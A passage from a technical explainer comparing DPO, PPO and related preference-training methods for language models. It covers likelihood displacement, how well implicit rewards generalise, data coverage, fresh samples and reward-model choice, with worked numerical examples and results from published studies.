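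Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a DPO policy has to choose each token according to how well the reference policy would go on from there, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's own behaviour. This function is harder to represent at the same model size, which may explain why a small reward model often works acceptably for a much larger policy. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods are equal again.

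With finite data, DPO can also be less accurate than learning a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a task whose reward depends on only k of d features. Reward learning can exploit this sparsity, so its error after n preference pairs is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n. With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 100,000 pairs, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. In this example, the bounds favour the separate reward model only below roughly a million pairs.

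Yang and colleagues add a condition, claiming that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective if and only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Nothing in the derivation requires this, and the running example is hard to reconcile with the claim. C scores 1 more than B, but the optimal policy still produces B more often, so the condition fails. The implicit rewards of C and B still differ by exactly 1, and DPO with unlimited pairs would arrive at this same policy.

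They are right that the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference policy, so it can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. But the optimum of reinforcement learning can also favour that answer, if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that put the preferred answer ahead, which changes the objective that the two methods shared.

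### Responses missing from the pairs

The equivalence also assumes that the pairs cover every response the policy might produce. If all pairs instead compare A with B, and the labels follow the scores, the loss is lowest when B is 2.17 times as likely as A (0.8, the ratio under the reference policy, times e), whatever the probability of C. Three quite different policies therefore have the same loss, 0.582.

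| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference policy | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No C | 0.315 | 0.685 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.685 |
| Optimal policy at β = 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.26 | 0.467 |
| Mostly C | 0.0315 | 0.0685 | 0.9 | 1.77 | 0.069 |

The last policy puts nearly all its probability on a response that appears in none of the preference pairs, and its expected gold reward is far below the reference policy's 0.4. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss through the reference policy. That holds only for responses in the pairs, because neither the preferences nor the KL penalty directly affects any other response.

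From the third policy, PPO's next updates would make C less likely, even with the reward model that overrates C. C's score is 2, but its KL penalty under that policy is log 9, about 2.20, so its total reward is −0.20, compared with 2.76 for both A and B. An explicit reward model trained on the same A–B pairs would also give C a score that the data don't determine, but the penalty limits how far a wrong score can raise C's probability. At β = 1, any score between 0 and 2 gives C a probability between 0.06 and 0.32, and a probability of 0.9 would require a score of nearly 5.

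### Likelihood displacement

The loss allows the third policy but does not by itself push training towards it. If gradient descent could adjust the three responses separately, training on A–B pairs would raise B's log weight by 0.5, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C would then be 0.285, 0.620 and 0.094, with C almost where it began. In a language model it can't, because the responses share tokens and parameters, so a change meant for A and B also affects C.

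Suppose training can change only how strongly the policy favours one feature, such as an emphatic tone, and that A, B and C have 0, 1 and 3 units of it. Separating B from A by the required gap of 1 multiplies B's weight by e and C's by e³. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559. B has dropped from 0.4 to 0.302, although labellers usually chose it, and C has gained all the probability that A and B lost, although C was not in any labelled comparison.

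*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable during training even as the loss falls. It reports that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. The study traces these failures to pairs whose two responses are too similar. The same happens in the example. If B had 3 units of the feature instead of 1, a much smaller change would separate it from A, and the policy would end at 0.269, 0.585 and 0.146. The study also introduces CHES, a score that measures how similar the two responses are in the model's hidden representations (its internal numerical encoding of a text). Removing the pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the harm in the study's safety tests.

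The preferred response's probability can fall even when training is working correctly. At β = 0.5, the exact optimum for the reward model's scores lowers B's probability from 0.4 to 0.33 because C scores higher than B. Anyone monitoring a DPO run therefore has to check which responses gained probability as well as which lost it. The same fall can happen with a separate reward model. A reward model that used only the feature above would score the responses 0, 1 and 3, and exact reinforcement learning at β = 1 would produce the same probabilities of 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559. A separate reward model helps here only if it generalises differently from the policy.

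### How well the implicit reward judges new text

Any DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model, since its implicit reward can rank responses it has never seen. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) was an early study of how well this works, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) draws on such work to call poor generalisation under distribution shift a critical weakness of the implicit reward. This was puzzling because implicit and explicit reward models can share the same starting network, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the network's hidden representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

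Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used a simple test to isolate the difference between explicit and implicit reward models. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. They then trained both kinds of reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly on the original wording. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models did so only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

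The researchers then used two real datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (maths solutions), and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For UltraFeedback, the reworded test consisted of paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new domains were maths and code. For RewardMATH, the reworded test was another set of maths problems, and the new domains were chat and code. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, and the average gap between the two scores in a pair, in standard deviations.

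| Training data | Test data | Explicit, accuracy | Implicit, accuracy | Explicit, score gap | Implicit, score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 0.988 | 0.515 | 1.667 | 1.035 |
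| RewardMATH | New domain | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.755 | 0.604 |

The implicit reward did clearly worse than the explicit one on reworded text, but better when the training data was chat and the test data was maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result, so the evidence doesn't show that implicit rewards generalise badly overall. The explicit models also had larger score gaps in every row. This matters if the reward model is used for PPO or a similar algorithm, because Razin's earlier work showed that low reward variance slows such training.

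One explanation for why implicit reward models fail on reworded text comes from following a single training step. When an explicit reward model learns from a pair, the score of an unseen response rises if its hidden representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Paraphrases have similar representations, so their scores rise or fall together. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the response's tokens match those in the training pair. Token probabilities sum to one, so making one word more likely tends to make its alternatives less likely, including words that mean the same. The reward of a paraphrase can therefore fall when the reward of the original rises.

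Razin and colleagues prove that, when responses are one token long and hidden representations are fixed, training never changes the difference between the implicit rewards of two tokens absent from the training pairs, so the model's accuracy on them stays at exactly 50 per cent. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations are well organised. The proof covers a much simpler setting than the experiments, in which the researchers trained all the parameters on responses of ordinary length.

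An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit model, yet it could not generate a single correct route. This is possible because implicit reward measures a change in probability. At β = 1, an answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to three in a billion gains an implicit reward of 1.1, but the model will still almost never produce it. The result counts against other researchers' suggestion that the implicit reward is worse because its model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues also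 gave explicit models access to the representations of intermediate tokens and removed the reference policy from implicit ones, but neither change explained the difference in performance.

### How an explicit reward model returns

Many DPO pipelines now train an explicit reward model and use it to label new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual procedure, iterative DPO.

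1. Train an explicit reward model on the existing preference pairs.
2. Take a new batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
3. Score the responses with the reward model.
4. For each prompt, pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as preferred and rejected.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, then return to step 2 with the updated policy.

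If the policy in the example produces A, A, B and C for a prompt, the reward model's scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the new pair is C over A, with B unused. Only the order of the scores affects the result, so multiplying them all by ten or adding the same offset to each changes nothing. This makes iterative DPO less sensitive than RLOO to the scale of a reward model, but it also discards the reward model's uncertainty. The scores imply that C beats A 88 per cent of the time, but the new label treats C's win as certain, even though the two have equal gold rewards.

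Sampling from the current policy supplies the missing responses but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. If the policy has drifted toward C, then C appears in the next round's samples and the reward model scores it. A reward model that scores C correctly will label it the loser in pairs with B, and training on those pairs will reverse the drift. One that overrates C will label it the winner, and training will add to the drift.

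Zhang and colleagues examined this dependence by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and flipping some of its labels. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and averaged its win rates against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers. After one round of iterative DPO, the win rate was 41.2 per cent with clean labels and 40.9 per cent with 30 per cent of labels flipped. With 45 per cent flipped, it fell to 19.3 per cent, and the average gold reward was lower than before training. Offline DPO had a win rate of 37.6 per cent on the same noisy labels. With clean labels, offline DPO reached 63.3 per cent, while iterative DPO rose to 61.8 and then 72.7 per cent in later rounds.

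The explicit reward model learned from the same pairs as offline DPO and can't contain more information than they do, so the gain with clean labels needs another explanation. Fresh responses are one possible source, and Zhang and colleagues point to the reward model's form as another. Starting from the same checkpoint, their explicit model matched the gold preference probabilities more closely than the implicit one and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled responses. In a separate test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit model could memorise them all, while the explicit model's accuracy on them stayed at chance. The implicit form is evidently flexible enough to fit noise, and this may reduce its accuracy on new text.

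A method called DP3O separates the two sources by bringing in the explicit reward model without any new responses. It keeps the original pairs but mixes each label with the reward model's estimate of how likely the preferred response is to win. If the estimate is 0.73 and the method relies on it entirely, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the two responses differ by 1, so training no longer pushes that gap to grow without limit. DP3O reached a win rate of 68.0 per cent, about halfway between offline and iterative DPO. Taking the estimates from an implicit reward model instead gave worse results. This is good evidence that the form of the reward model matters even without new responses, though the gold standard was also an explicit reward model, which may have made the explicit model's task easier.

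Online DPO shortens the cycle further. It draws new pairs from the current policy throughout training, and a reward model, a person or another language model labels them. Some versions prompt the policy itself to compare the answers. Shi and colleagues show that choosing pairs differently can bring online DPO close to reinforcement learning. Their sampler draws some pairs from the policy. In the others, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy, and the other from a version pulled back toward it. At β = 1 the pulled-back version is the reference policy itself. With this mixture, the DPO gradient approximates the gradient of the penalised objective if the implicit reward is already close to the true one. If the fit is poor or the rewards are large, the approximation can fail and training may diverge. Better sampling also can't compensate for a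 policy that can't represent the optimum. Shi and colleagues give a case in which online DPO with this sampler still performs worse than reinforcement learning.

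## Choosing between offline and online training

Offline DPO needs a preference dataset and two models in memory, while PPO needs the same dataset, a reward model trained on it and new responses generated throughout training. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues recorded training times for a policy with 13 billion parameters. DPO took 9 hours on about 61,000 preference pairs. PPO took about three days, after roughly 10 hours of reward-model training, and spent more than 95 per cent of that time generating responses. On average, the PPO models scored 0.7 points higher out of 100. That is a small gain for so much extra training time, but results varied widely between datasets, reward models and tasks.

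### DPO and PPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2 and already trained to follow instructions. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same pairs. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. They averaged each model's results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model's average was 56.8. The last four columns of the table give PPO's score minus DPO's.

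| Preference data | DPO, average | PPO, average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

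PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but on two of them its lead was 0.3 points or less. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the same PPO set-up scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback in this comparison and 61.7 in a separate test of training speed. That gap is almost as large as PPO's average advantage.

In two categories, a single dataset accounts for most of the difference between PPO and DPO. PPO's average 2.3-point lead on safety comes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by volunteers who, the researchers suggest, tend to prefer more toxic answers. Training on that data made the model less safe with both algorithms, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and only to 79.4 with PPO. PPO's average 2.5-point deficit on truthfulness comes largely from Nectar, and on UltraFeedback PPO was ahead. Coding was the only category in which PPO led on every dataset.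 The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain part of their advantage in reasoning.

Data mattered much more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best results came from synthetic data in which a model had rated each answer separately on several aspects, such as helpfulness and honesty. HelpSteer, which also has separate ratings, produced nearly the same average with 9,270 pairs as HH-RLHF did with 158,530. The quality of the judgements seems to matter more than the quality of the answers. Restricting UltraFeedback to answers from its strongest, middling or weakest models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. A developer with poor preference pairs would therefore gain more from replacing them than from switching to PPO.

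### What a better reward model adds

A developer can improve a separate reward model without changing the policy. Ivison and colleagues tried a larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, and a broader training set, which combined six datasets into about 260,000 pairs and included correct and incorrect maths solutions. They evaluated each reward model in best-of-16 sampling and on RewardBench, which tests whether it scores the better of two responses higher. They then ran PPO with each one on UltraFeedback prompts.

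| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | School maths (GSM8K) after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 but raised the policy's average by only 0.6 points. Most of this improvement came from school maths. Adding broader data to the reward model's training lowered the policy's maths score at both sizes. The 70B reward model trained on mixed data raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions, but the policy's overall average was still lower than with the smaller reward model trained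 on UltraFeedback alone.

The larger reward model also worked with a weaker KL penalty, so the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the 70B models, while the 13B model's policies got much worse as β fell. Another advantage was that it made better use of prompts without preference labels, which offline DPO can't use at all. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70B reward model, PPO raised the policy's maths score from 46 to 62 per cent. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on maths prompts than on prompts like those in its training data, probably because it generalised poorly to them. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general set lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

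The results of online training also depend on when it stops and which benchmark is used. In a PPO run of three passes through the prompts with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving throughout. Scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether the model followed instructions, peaked after half a pass, and GSM8K scores peaked after one.

These results describe one family of models, now several generations old. The researchers warn that other model families may behave differently.

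### Isolating the effect of fresh samples

PPO and DPO differ in their loss functions and the models they train, as well as in where their responses come from, so comparing them can't show what fresh samples contribute. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. Offline training used response pairs from a fixed dataset, while online training sampled both responses from the current policy and used a preference model trained on that same dataset to choose the winner.

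The researchers compared offline and online training at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, using a stronger preference model as the gold standard. On all four datasets, both versions improved and then declined as the divergence grew, but the online version reached a higher peak and was ahead at most levels of divergence. Its lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. The comparison favoured offline training in that the researchers pooled results from many offline settings but used a single untuned setting online. However, they did not match the two on computation, and doing so would make the online version look worse.

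This result is surprising because the online version had no extra information about what people prefer. Its rewards came only from a preference model learned from the offline version's data. In robotics or games, online training has an obvious advantage because the environment returns true rewards.

Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons.

- Online training sees a more varied set of responses.
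- The offline dataset contains poor responses.
- Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad ones.
- The contrastive loss, which compares two responses, is at fault.
- The policies are too small.

None of these explanations convincingly accounted for the gap between online and offline training. The gap remained with a non-contrastive loss and with larger policies. Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, yet they wrote worse responses. This can happen because a policy can rank every labelled pair correctly and still put most of its probability on a response that appears in none of them. Offline training did improve reliably when it used responses close to those of the starting policy.

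### Coverage

Coverage is how well the dataset represents the responses that the trained policy may produce. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that poor coverage harms DPO more than PPO. They first prove that every policy PPO could reach by exploiting an error in the reward model is also a solution for DPO. If a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the policy that is exactly optimal for it has an implicit reward equal to the reward model's scores, up to a constant for each prompt. That policy therefore predicts the same preferences as the reward model and has the lowest possible DPO loss.

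According to the theorem, DPO also has solutions that PPO lacks. The proof uses a response that is missing from the preference pairs and has zero probability under the reference policy. PPO's penalised objective keeps that probability at zero, while the DPO loss allows it to be 0.9.

The claim that DPO has solutions PPO lacks depends on some response having zero probability, but a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. Each DPO solution then defines an implicit reward that fits the preference pairs equally well, and exact reinforcement learning on that reward returns the same policy. If the reward model can take any form, the two methods therefore have the same solutions. The theorem alone can't explain a practical difference between PPO and DPO. That difference depends on which of the many solutions training reaches.

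The researchers' small experiment is more informative on that point. They trained simple neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each and left many pairs out of the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting much probability to them.

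The optimal policy from the first section shows how much protection the penalty gives. Its probability for a response is the reference probability times exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest score. It follows that

π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β ).

In the three-response example at β = 1, the scores span 2, so training can make no response more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as before (C becomes 3.2 times as likely). Any response the trained policy will produce therefore also appears in pairs sampled from the reference policy, at no less than about a seventh of the rate. DPO places no such limit on a response missing from its pairs. Shi and colleagues credit Song and colleagues (2024) with the related result that online DPO works under milder coverage conditions than offline DPO.

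The bound assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy and that β is large relative to the spread of the scores. Either assumption may fail. UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models that do not include Tülu 2, so the first assumption fails when Tülu 2 is the reference policy. Several of these studies use β = 0.05, at which a spread of 2 allows a response to become e⁴⁰ times as likely, a factor too large to limit the policy in practice.

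The experimental evidence supports a narrower version of the coverage explanation. Xu and colleagues found on real safety data that DPO's results depended strongly on how far the policy's outputs were from the preference data, and improved when this distance was reduced. Tang and colleagues found that variety alone did not explain the gap between online and offline training, but that closeness to the starting policy helped. Coverage therefore seems useful when it includes responses that the policy is likely to write. Even this coverage is not essential, since DPO on UltraFeedback raised Tülu 2's average by 4.2 points.

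### A reward that is simpler than the policy

A second explanation, which Shi and colleagues summarise from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), concerns the reward model rather than the fresh samples. If a reward model and a policy can express exactly the same preferences, reinforcement learning and DPO produce equally good policies. The hypothesis is that real rewards are often simpler than their optimal policies. If so, fitting the reward takes fewer preference pairs and narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

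The three-response example shows why a policy can be more complicated than its reward. Suppose each response is two tokens long, and B and C begin with the same token while A begins with another. Under the reference policy each opening token has probability 0.5, and the shared one leads to B 80 per cent of the time and to C 20 per cent. To choose the opening token, the optimal policy at β = 1 needs a value for each. The value of A's opening is its score, 0. The value of the shared opening is

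log( 0.8 × e¹ + 0.2 × e² ) = 1.30.

If the reference policy continued with B and C equally often, the policy would have to learn a value of 1.62 instead, while a reward model would still learn only the scores 0, 1 and 2.

Shi and colleagues tested the predicted saving in data with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. As the data became scarcer, the explicit model learned the preferences more accurately than the DPO policy, for both helpfulness and safety labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that an explicit preference model did better than an implicit one, using about 4,700 training prompts. Both studies are small. PPO's consistent lead in coding on Tülu 2 also fits the prediction if good code is easier to recognise than to write, but that comparison did not test whether it is.

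The explanation fails when the reward is as complicated as the policy. For example, if responses are only one token long, no tokens follow the first, so the values the policy must learn are just the reward scores. Any advantage over DPO should also shrink as preference data become plentiful. Giving DPO fresh samples would not alone remove the advantage, because the policy would still have to learn the harder function.

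Tang and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, even though they found little relation between how accurately a policy classified pairs and how well it wrote. Their offline policies gained accuracy on a fixed dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues examined which responses a model could recognise as best and worst among new samples from a policy. Accuracy on new samples is closer to what a training algorithm needs from a reward.

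### Relative capacity

In Shi and colleagues' account, described in the previous section, the better method depends on what each model can represent. The table lists the cases, including those for online DPO, assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. "At least as good" means that the method is also strictly better in some cases.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
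|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reinforcement learning and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | Reinforcement learning is at least as good as DPO, online or offline |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No, with exactly the same limits | Reinforcement learning and offline DPO are equally good, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, with different limits | Either can win |

They tested these predictions on GPT-2, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when the reward was exact and the policy was weakened. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weakened, and also when both were. The researchers attribute this last result to the reward model being more restricted than the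 policy.

The theoretical results favouring online DPO assume that people with the true preferences label every new pair of responses. Online DPO therefore receives correct judgements throughout training, while reinforcement learning relies on what its reward model learned earlier. A developer with a fixed dataset cannot collect these new labels. If the imperfect reward model labels the new pairs instead, online DPO inherits that model's errors too.

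Older results fit this account if we consider which model was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO could beat PPO, but Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that test started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. Online training with a small reward model can still beat DPO, however. In Reddy and colleagues' bias experiments, PPO with a 0.1-billion-parameter reward model reduced toxicity less than DPO did, but GRPO with the same reward model reduced it more than DPO.

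Other evidence fits the theory less well. If limited policies were the main reason for DPO's deficit, larger policies should close the gap, but Tang and colleagues did not see this in the sizes they tried. Zhang and colleagues found that the implicit form of the reward was more flexible than the explicit form, since only the implicit form could memorise random labels. Their policies seemed to do badly because they had too much freedom and too little data, not because they couldn't represent the answer. The theory is most useful for showing that no method is best in every case. Developers can't use it to work out in advance which row of the table a real model belongs to, because nobody knows the true reward.

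### Training that is partly online

There are many options between training on a fixed dataset and training only on fresh samples. For example, a trainer can generate a large batch of responses and take several update steps on it, so that the later steps use responses from a slightly outdated policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this with PPO on UltraFeedback. They normally generated 64 responses for each update. Generating 512 at a time and taking eight updates cut training from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling four responses per prompt in batches of 256 prompts recovered half of the drop in score, and training took 32 hours.

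DPO averaged 61.0 on the same data. With slightly stale samples, PPO lost almost all of its advantage over DPO on this dataset, along with most of its extra computing cost. The differences are close to the variation between runs, so they don't establish how much fresh samples help, but they suggest that developers who use PPO should keep its samples fresh. The larger batches also made training unstable at first because the value model fell behind the policy. The researchers fixed this by recomputing the predicted values and token probabilities before each update.

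Iterative DPO is closer still to offline training, with only a few rounds of new responses. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to separate the effect of new responses from the effect of an explicit preference model. The table adds win rates for more variants to those given in the previous section.

| Responses | Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Original (offline DPO) | 63.3% |
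| Fixed dataset | Original, mixed with the explicit model's probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0% |
| New in each of three rounds | Winner chosen by the implicit model | 66.8% |
| New in each of three rounds | Winner chosen by the explicit model (iterative DPO) | 72.7% |
| New in each of three rounds | The explicit model's probabilities (iterative DP3O) | 74.3% |

Adding new responses alone improved offline DPO by 3.5 points, while DP3O, which uses an explicit reward model but no new responses, improved it by 4.7. Iterative DPO with both improved it by 9.4. Both therefore appear to help, whereas in 2024 most researchers attributed the gap between offline and online training to new responses. A developer can gain the benefit of an explicit reward model without repeatedly generating responses.

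DP3O's target for each pair mixes the original label with the explicit model's probability p that the preferred response wins:

α + (1 − α) p,

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. With p = 0.73 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.865, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.86. With α = 1 the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Soft labels alone do not explain the benefit. Two DPO variants that softened every label by the same fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO, with win rates of 54.7 and 58.3 per cent, so the useful information is in how the probabilities differ between pairs.

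The drawback is that the policy can learn the reward model's errors. In the three-response example, labellers choose B over C 73 per cent of the time, but the reward model predicts 27 per cent. With α = 0.5 and many labels, DP3O's average target is 0.5, so the policy learns that the two are equally good. Offline DPO on the same labels would learn the correct preference. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, soft labels also reduce the random variation in the loss but add bias when the explicit model is wrong.

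Fresh samples still helped when the labels were moderately noisy, but when the labels were almost random, each round made the policy worse. After the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the labels, DP3O had a win rate of 59.6 per cent, compared with 54.4 for three rounds of iterative DPO and 49.1 for offline DPO. At 45 per cent, where the labels are almost random, DP3O and offline DPO had similar win rates of 39.9 and 37.6, while iterative DPO fell to 11.3.

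DP3O took 1.55 hours in these tests, including the time for the explicit model, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. The researchers call its results comparable to those of iterative DPO, which overstates them given the difference of nearly 5 points. DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller with larger policies. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, it scored 17.6 per cent against DPO's 15.1 for Mistral-7B, and 19.3 against 18.2 for Llama-3-8B, with no difference on a second chat benchmark. Both methods reduced school-maths accuracy relative to the starting models, though DP3O reduced it less.

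### Matching the method to the conditions

A separate reward model is most clearly useful when preference pairs are scarce, or when a developer has many relevant prompts without labels. Fresh samples are worth collecting when the available pairs differ from the policy's own answers and the reward is good enough to judge new ones. The case for full online training is strongest when the reward is nearly exact. Xu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming, though Ivison and colleagues note that those comparisons relied on ground-truth rewards. PPO's results also depended on careful tuning, including large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one.

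Available memory can determine the choice regardless of other considerations. DPO uses two models and PPO uses four. If each model has 13 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights take about 52 gigabytes for DPO and 104 for PPO. PPO also stores gradients and optimiser data for the two models it trains, while DPO trains only one. RLOO and GRPO need no value model but still generate responses throughout training. The time ratios below come from the Tülu 2 runs for PPO and from Zhang and colleagues' small tests for the other methods, so they are only rough guides.

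| Condition | Choice it favours | Time relative to offline DPO | Models in memory during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels are poor or unsuited to the task | Better data, before any change of algorithm | None beyond collecting the data | No change |
| Good pairs, with responses similar to the policy's own, and a small budget | Offline DPO | 1 | Policy and reference |
| Few or moderately noisy pairs, and no budget for repeated generation | DP3O | About 1.7 | Policy and reference, once the explicit model has scored the pairs |
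| Pairs unlike the policy's own responses, and a reasonably accurate reward model | Iterative DPO | About 2.9 | Policy and reference, with the reward model loaded to score each round |
| A strong reward model and many unlabelled prompts from the target task | PPO, RLOO or GRPO | About 9 for PPO, including the reward model | Policy, reference and reward model, plus a value model for PPO |
| Answers that a program can check | PPO, RLOO or GRPO, with the check as the reward | High, because generation takes most of the time | As above, without the reward model |
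| A reward model much weaker than the policy | Offline DPO, or online DPO if people can label new responses | 1 offline; online also needs generation and labelling | Policy and reference |

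## Choosing a reward model for a given policy and algorithm

Public leaderboards rank reward models by how often they prefer the better answer, but a top-ranked model can produce a worse policy than a lower-ranked one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with 17 reward models. The three with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at picking answers in best-of-16 sampling, but they produced worse policies than reward models that scored about 20 points lower.

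### What a leaderboard measures

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. Razin and colleagues distinguish on-policy accuracy, measured on pairs sampled from the policy to be trained, from off-policy accuracy, measured on pairs from any other source. A leaderboard uses the same responses for every user, so it measures off-policy accuracy for almost all of them. Malik and colleagues' benchmark, for example, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, drawn from a pool of 20 models and some human writers, and guessing scores 25 per cent.

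A reward model's on-policy accuracy can change when only the policy changes. In the three-response example, the reward model ranks A and B correctly but B and C incorrectly. (A and C have equal gold rewards, so that pair doesn't count.) Under the reference policy, A is compared with B five times as often as B is compared with C, so accuracy is 83 per cent. Under the optimal policy at β = 1, accuracy is 40 per cent because C is much more common.

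### Why policy gradient needs spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a second reward model gives A, B and C scores of 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The two models rank the responses identically, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. Their reward variance differs greatly. Under the reference policy the first model's scores have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of

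0.5 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 1.4² = 0.44,

while the second model's scores have a variance of 0.0011, which is 400 times smaller.

PPO, RLOO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which sample responses and change the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. If each response had its own adjustable log weight, the gradient for that weight would be

π(y) × ( r(y) − mean reward ).

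The first reward model pushes A, B and C by −0.30, 0.16 and 0.14. The second pushes them by −0.015, 0.008 and 0.007.

Razin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They ask how long policy gradient takes to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount, where the reward can be the proxy, the gold reward or any other. The time is at least

constant × ( average reward variance )^(−1/3),

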